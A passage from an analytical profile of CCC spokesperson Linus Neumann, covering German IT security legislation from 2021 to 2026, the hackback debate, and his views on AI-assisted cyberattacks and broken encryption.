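Neumann's more serious objection was to an exception in the same clause, which freed the BSI from telling a system's owner about a flaw if "overriding security interests" stood in the way. Neumann and his co-authors called it brazen to demand a power to find flaws for the owners' benefit and then drop the duty to inform them on the same page. They wanted the BSI to be required to inform those affected, work towards a fix and warn the public in due course. At the hearing, Neumann added that the club would have to consider whether it could still in good conscience send people who had found a flaw to the BSI.

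Under § 7c, the BSI could order telecommunications providers to redirect the traffic that infected computers send to their controllers. Providers already did this, and Neumann and his three colleagues thought the BSI should step in only when the providers could not. The BSI could also order providers to send commands that would remove specific malicious software from customers' devices. Neumann and his colleagues understood the purpose but asked whether this included machines in factories and hospitals, and who would pay if something went wrong, for instance if the malicious software contained a hidden routine that deleted the victim's files. They demanded that the BSI try milder measures first and that an independent body with full access review each case afterwards.

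Herpig went further and wanted to delete the clean-up power, but the operation against Emotet, malicious software that often led to ransomware infections, was a recent example in the power's favour. Investigators took over Emotet's servers in January 2021, and German police used them to distribute an update that removed the software from infected machines that April. This apparently caused no serious damage, but one careful operation does not justify leaving the limits of such a power vague.

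### Huawei and the security label

The most controversial clause was § 9b, often called the "Lex Huawei" after the Chinese manufacturer of mobile network equipment. It let the interior ministry forbid critical components from a supplier it considered untrustworthy. Neumann and his colleagues called the debate ridiculous. They wrote that nobody had shown the public any proof against Huawei, while Germany had ignored well-documented attacks on networks by American intelligence services.

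They then argued that a malicious supplier would find spying much more attractive than switching off a network. A shutdown would be an act of war and would lose the supplier its business around the world, while spying could go unnoticed for years. A clever supplier would use a "bugdoor", a deliberate flaw that looks like an honest mistake. Yet the bill's list of ways in which a component might endanger a network covered availability and integrity but left out confidentiality, which is what spying violates.

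Neumann and his colleagues wanted regular security audits of all suppliers and systems that detect unusual traffic inside the network, instead of judging suppliers by their country. They said Europe could openly subsidise its own manufacturers if it wanted to keep them in business. But their own account of bugdoors weakens the case for relying on audits. If such flaws are so hard to find, audits will miss some, and it then matters whether a foreign government can pressure the supplier.

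Klaus Gärditz, a law professor whom the CDU/CSU had nominated, criticised the same clause for the opposite reason. He called it an "anti-security law" because the ministry could hardly ever use it. The ministry would have had one month to get every other ministry to agree, and would have had to prove that the supplier had made false statements. He also thought the clause unconstitutionally vague. Gärditz and Schallbruch believed that trust in a supplier's home country was a legitimate political question. Schallbruch and Sebastian Artz of the industry association Bitkom wanted to separate that question from technical certification. Atug worried that removing components already in use could cause the outages the law was supposed to prevent.

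There was less disagreement about § 9c, which introduced a voluntary security label for consumer products. Manufacturers would themselves declare that a product met the requirements, and the BSI would get 25 posts to run the scheme. Neumann and his colleagues compared this to fighting a pandemic by appealing to personal responsibility. Someone who buys a cheap, insecure camera often doesn't suffer from it, because criminals use such devices to attack other people. Atug and Herpig also opposed the label. Atug pointed out that a manufacturer could use it while sales were good, then drop both the label and the updates and keep selling the product.

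Neumann instead wanted to make insecurity expensive for manufacturers. They would be liable if they failed to fix known flaws within a reasonable time, and each product would carry a minimum shelf life during which they had to supply updates. If they stopped early, they would have to publish the source code so that others could take over. Neumann returned to this proposal when Lindholz asked what he thought of the help that the German states already offered small companies. He explained well why careful manufacturers are at a disadvantage, but didn't assess the states' programmes.

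### The dispute over the BSI's independence

The six experts disagreed most clearly about who should oversee the BSI. Neumann wanted to remove it from the interior ministry's control and named the federal data protection commissioner as a model. Atug and Herpig also wanted more independence but would accept a milder version modeled on the Federal Statistical Office, in which the BSI would base its work on scientific findings and answer to whichever ministry was responsible for the subject.

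Schallbruch replied that the BSI was not a research institute. It gives orders to companies and protects government networks, and if no minister could instruct it, parliament could not hold a minister responsible for its mistakes. Gärditz considered full independence practically impossible under the constitution. He added that the data protection commissioner was a poor comparison because EU law requires that office to be independent.

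Schallbruch also denied that the BSI had a double role. He said federal authorities already had to report vulnerabilities to it, and that it had only checked the security concept of the state trojan. Atug answered that the problem was the exceptions for secret information, and Herpig proposed deleting one of them. Neumann said it was the CCC that had checked the trojan, once it finally got a copy, and had found it incompatible with the constitution.

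Gärditz and Schallbruch had the better argument on full independence for the BSI, but Neumann's main concern doesn't depend on it. Parliament could forbid anyone to order the BSI to keep a vulnerability secret, while leaving the minister in charge of everything else. The club also demanded this in its statement, and nobody at the hearing showed that the constitution would prevent it.

### What parliament changed

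All six experts criticised the bill, though Gärditz and Schallbruch supported its aims. Bernstiel said the bill was not as bad as the experts made it sound and that the coalition wanted to pass it before the election. His colleague Philipp Amthor spoke of suggestions for improvement. Sebastian Hartmann of the SPD, the other governing party, was more open to the criticism and said that Gärditz had shaken § 9b to its foundations.

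The Bundestag passed the act on 23 April 2021, after rewriting § 9b. The ministry now had two months to forbid the first use of a component and could extend that period. It had to consult the other ministries but no longer needed their agreement. It could act if a component was likely to endanger public order or security, and could take into account whether a foreign government controlled the supplier. Most of this followed Gärditz's advice and made the clause stronger, which was not what Neumann had wanted. But parliament also added confidentiality to the list of things a component might endanger, as the club had demanded. The government eventually dealt with Huawei through negotiation, and in 2024 the network operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

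The BSI stayed under the interior ministry, but under the act it now performs its tasks for the ministries on the basis of scientific and technical findings. This was a small part of what Atug and Herpig had proposed. The act also kept the clean-up orders, the voluntary label and an exception in § 7b for overriding security interests.

The next government, a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, promised in 2021 to make the BSI more independent and oblige all state bodies to report vulnerabilities to it. The coalition broke up before doing either. Its successor put the EU's NIS2 directive into German law in late 2025, more than a year after the deadline. The new law dropped the category of large companies "of special public interest", which both Neumann and Schallbruch had criticised, and extended security and reporting duties to roughly 30,000 companies and institutions. It also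 eased the rules for banning components from distrusted suppliers. The BSI still answers to the interior ministry, the label is voluntary, and there is no general duty to report vulnerabilities without exceptions. The dispute continued in 2026 over a bill on active cyber defence.

Neumann's economic proposals fared better, mostly because of EU legislation. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require manufacturers to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of its rules are due to apply from December 2027. A new EU directive on product liability also covers software. Since 2022 Germany has had a public fund for important open-source software, much like the organisation Neumann and his colleagues asked for in 2021.

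## What Neumann says about AI, cyberattacks and encryption

Neumann explained his views on artificial intelligence in two interviews in 2026, one in June about cyberattacks and one in December about encryption. His speaker profile for the Chaos Computer Club's 2023 camp jokingly opens with two paragraphs of praise for him and his podcast and then credits them to ChatGPT, but it contains no opinion on the technology.

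### AI and ordinary cyberattacks

The June interview appeared on deutschland.de, a website that presents Germany to readers abroad. The site introduced Neumann as a spokesperson of the CCC, but the views he gave were his own. When Lüber asked what AI was changing, Neumann said that it helped both attackers and defenders. It made technical vulnerabilities much easier to find, but unfortunately also easier to exploit, so defenders had to keep their systems updated. He said that it had also made it easier to get into cybercrime, and that social engineering had become easier, better and more successful.

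He did not think that AI had changed what attackers do. They still hold data to ransom and delete the backups so that victims can't restore their systems. Because this works almost everywhere, the criminals can specialise. Most of them, he told Lüber, are not particularly skilled and exploit widely known errors, so solid IT skills would solve most of the problems. He added that no system is ever finished and that every system fails sooner or later, so an organisation also has to prepare for failure.

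His advice to install updates only helps once an update exists, and AI may find flaws faster than a program's maintainers can fix them. In that case "attackers and defenders alike" sounds too balanced, because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen et al., 2024) is relevant to what Neumann said about social engineering. It describes an experiment in which 101 people were sent forged emails. An AI researched and wrote personal emails for some of them, and 54 per cent of this group clicked on the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12 per cent clicked on the link in ordinary mass phishing emails. AI had made good forgeries cheaper, though not better than an expert's, and the models have improved a lot since. Cheap, well-written forgeries strengthen the case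 Neumann made in his talks on human error for systems that don't depend on alert users.

The June interview did not touch on the regulation of AI, loss of control over it or catastrophic risk.

### The dispute over hackback

Lüber also asked about the government's plan for "active cyber defence", which Neumann opposed. He said that security is achieved by reducing vulnerabilities, "not by threatening counterattacks against criminals who have ...", and that Germany should invest in defence and resilience.

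The Bundestag debated the bill the next day, 25 June. The government's text gives the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police new powers. They may forbid someone to operate a dangerous IT system, and they may read, delete and change data. They may also redirect, restrict or stop data traffic, such as traffic between infected computers and the server that controls them. Other parts of the bill are more defensive. Internet users can choose to have known malicious addresses blocked, and digital services must pass on the BSI's warnings to the customers concerned, as telecommunications providers already do.

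In *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt (2026) told parliament that Germany was a daily target of espionage, sabotage and manipulation. He called prevention indispensable but said it was not enough. He warned that Germany would strike back at anyone who attacked it and could disrupt and destroy the attacker's infrastructure.

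Dobrindt denied that this was a hackback. He defined a hackback as revenge against an unrelated target, for example striking a country's energy supply after an attack on German hospitals. Hardly anyone in Germany has asked for that. He went on to defend something close to the usual meaning of the word, a strike on the attacker's own computers.

Sven Herpig, one of the experts at the 2021 hearing, criticised this sort of argument in a statement on the draft for his think tank, now called interface. He complained that years of debate had brought no notable progress apart from the BSI's powers to scan for weaknesses and order clean-ups. He blamed superficial discussion and deliberate obfuscation, giving the redefinition of "hackback" as an example. He also pointed out that the government wanted similar powers for the foreign intelligence service.

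*Germany's new Cyber Active Defense Law*, interface's summary of his statement, describes the threshold for countermeasures as relatively low and puts the economic damage from attacks at 267 billion euros a year. That figure matches the total in a 2024 survey by the industry association Bitkom, which also counted ordinary theft and sabotage. Bitkom attributed about 179 billion euros of the damage to cyberattacks, based on companies' own estimates.

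Bitkom took a position between Neumann's and the minister's. Bitkom's *Maßvolle Einführung von aktiver Cyberabwehr* (2026), listed in the parliamentary lobbying register, asks for a fundamental revision of the bill, with narrow powers, approval by a judge and no hackbacks. In its July statement, Bitkom wanted binding rules on which agency leads an operation and who is liable when it goes wrong. With its members' business also in mind, it warned that fewer security companies would invest in collecting technical data about attacks, which they do at considerable expense, if they had to hand the data to the BSI. On the day of the final vote, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management called the bill logical, given the threat, but warned of new security risks and heavy burdens for companies that had nothing to do with an attack.

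The industry federation BDI welcomed the powers as overdue, but it too warned against an escalating exchange between the state and criminals. According to its register entry, *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cyber-Sicherheit* (2026), AG KRITIS, the group of infrastructure specialists to which Manuel Atug belongs, wanted parliament to delete the hackback powers without replacing them.

The Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) lists the interior committee's hearing for 5 October. The CCC published a statement as a club that day. The government had called its bill a law to strengthen cybersecurity, but the club titled its statement *CCC warnt vor Gesetz zur Schwächung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), or "CCC warns against law to weaken cybersecurity". The opening sentence uses the word "hackback", which Dobrindt had rejected.

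Parliament passed the bill despite the objections. It had scheduled half an hour for the final debate on 12 November, according to Hausding's *Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). The CDU/CSU and the SPD voted for the bill, according to the news agency dpa's *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the states, also approved it, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reported on 20 November.

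Neumann's argument works well against the deterrence half of Dobrindt's case. A threat deters only people who have something to lose, and a gang that rents its servers under false names can rent others the next week. But Dobrindt also wanted to interrupt attacks already under way, which can help even if it deters no one. The police operation against Emotet in 2021, for example, cleaned many infected machines. Neumann's own camp talk of 2023 is also awkward for his argument, because the speakers had warned more than thirty companies using information from a gang's server, which an acquaintance had entered with the gang's own key.

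Looking around a server is less dangerous than deleting what is on it, however. Attackers like to work through relays, which may be other people's hacked computers, and the police may not know what else runs on them. If such a computer belongs to a hospital, a hasty deletion could cause the damage an attacker would. Gangs sometimes leave a key unprotected, but otherwise the police need a vulnerability to get in, so the new powers give the authorities another reason to keep vulnerabilities secret. The Chaos Computer Club had already opposed such secrecy before the same committee in 2021. An operation with a judge's approval, a known target and a plan for mistakes could be worth these risks. Neumann's order of priorities still seems right as a general policy, because repairing a flaw keeps out every gang that relied on it.

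### Rumours about broken encryption

At the end of November, specialists were passing on rumours that AI had broken established encryption methods. On 30 November, heise online's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) reported these rumours and mentioned a new panel of experts that would assess such research. The rumours had some basis, as the American AI company Anthropic had presented theoretical attacks on new encryption methods, according to Lausitzer Rundschau's *Galaktischer Aufwand* (2026). But *Gerüchte um geknackte Verschlüsselung entkräftet* (2026) reported on 1 December that experts called the computing effort for such an attack "galactic".

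The American intelligence agency NSA then advised moving to post-quantum cryptography, as did the BSI. In *Droht uns die Kryptokalypse, Herr Neumann?*, an interview for netzpolitik.org published on 5 December, Markus Reuter (2026) took the NSA's notice as a hint that commonly used encryption might soon be easier to crack.

Post-quantum cryptography uses methods that should withstand attack by a quantum computer. Much of the internet relies on asymmetric encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a public key but only the owner of the matching private key can open it. This is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, one such method, that would mean splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Ordinary computers take far too long to do this, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.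 Post-quantum methods use other mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. They run on ordinary computers, so people can switch before a large quantum computer exists.

The news was confusing because Anthropic's attacks were on new encryption methods, while the NSA's notice raised doubts about the old ones. The reassurance in the word "galactic" therefore applies only to Anthropic's attacks. Engineers can hedge by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. The BSI has recommended this for years.

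Reuter asked Neumann whether a "cryptocalypse" was coming. Neumann replied that two things were getting mixed up. One is the quantum computer, a different kind of machine that makes new ways of solving a problem possible. The other is the discovery of new algorithms for breaking encryption, whatever computer they run on, which brings forward what he called the encryption's best-before date. He found the public statements "rather nebulous". They suggested to him that somebody might have used AI to make some breakthrough that weakened certain widely used algorithms.

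### Broken in theory, broken in practice

Neumann defined cryptography as the attempt to create a mathematical problem that is easy to solve with the right key and, ideally, impossible without it. An encryption method is broken in theory if there is an easier solution than its designers assumed, or if computers become so powerful that the problem no longer counts as impossible. Whether it is broken in practice depends on how much effort an attack takes.

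The gap between the two can be very wide. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger found a way to recover a key of AES-128, a standard encryption method, with roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key. That counts as a break in theory, but the remaining work is still impossible to carry out, so people go on using AES-128 safely.

Neumann's example was A5/1, a cipher from 1987 that protected calls on second-generation mobile phones. Its 64-bit key has 2⁶⁴ possible values, about 18 quintillion. Neumann told Reuter that a combination of weaknesses in the implementation cut the effective length to 54 bits. Each lost bit halves the number of keys to try, so losing ten leaves about 18 quadrillion, 1,024 times fewer. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would need 585 years to try the full set and about seven months to try the reduced one.

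Rainbow tables brought the cost down further. These huge stores of precalculated results let an attacker do most of the computation once and then look up the answer for each intercepted call. At the CCC's 2009 congress, Karsten Nohl, the founder of Neumann's employer Security Research Labs, presented a project to compute such tables for A5/1. The tables came to about two terabytes. Neumann said an attack was possible but expensive at first, and intelligence services could afford it long before a teenager could. By 2026 a fairly good laptop was enough.

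Neumann mentioned in passing that A5/1 had been weak on purpose. The cryptographer Ross Anderson wrote in 1994 that NATO's intelligence agencies had argued in the 1980s over how strong mobile phone encryption should be. West Germany wanted it strong because of its long border with the Warsaw Pact, but lost the argument.

Neumann drew an economic lesson from the cipher's decline. If cracking one key costs a million euros on average, an attacker will attack only targets worth that much. The cost may eventually fall to 100 euros, which would make far more people worth attacking. This refines the 2021 slogan that a system is secure for everyone or for no one, because a weakness that at first endangers only a few valuable targets endangers everyone else once the price falls far enough.

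The example of A5/1 may understate how quickly AI could weaken encryption, though. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes twenty years to grow by a factor of 1,024, which leaves time to replace a cipher. A mathematical discovery can reduce the work of breaking a cipher by that factor or far more in a day, and its discoverers may keep it secret. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once decryption becomes easier. This hardly matters for card payments, since the cards will have expired. But medical records and the names of informants have to stay secret for decades, so those who hold them have good reason to switch ciphers early, even if Neumann is right that nothing breaks overnight.
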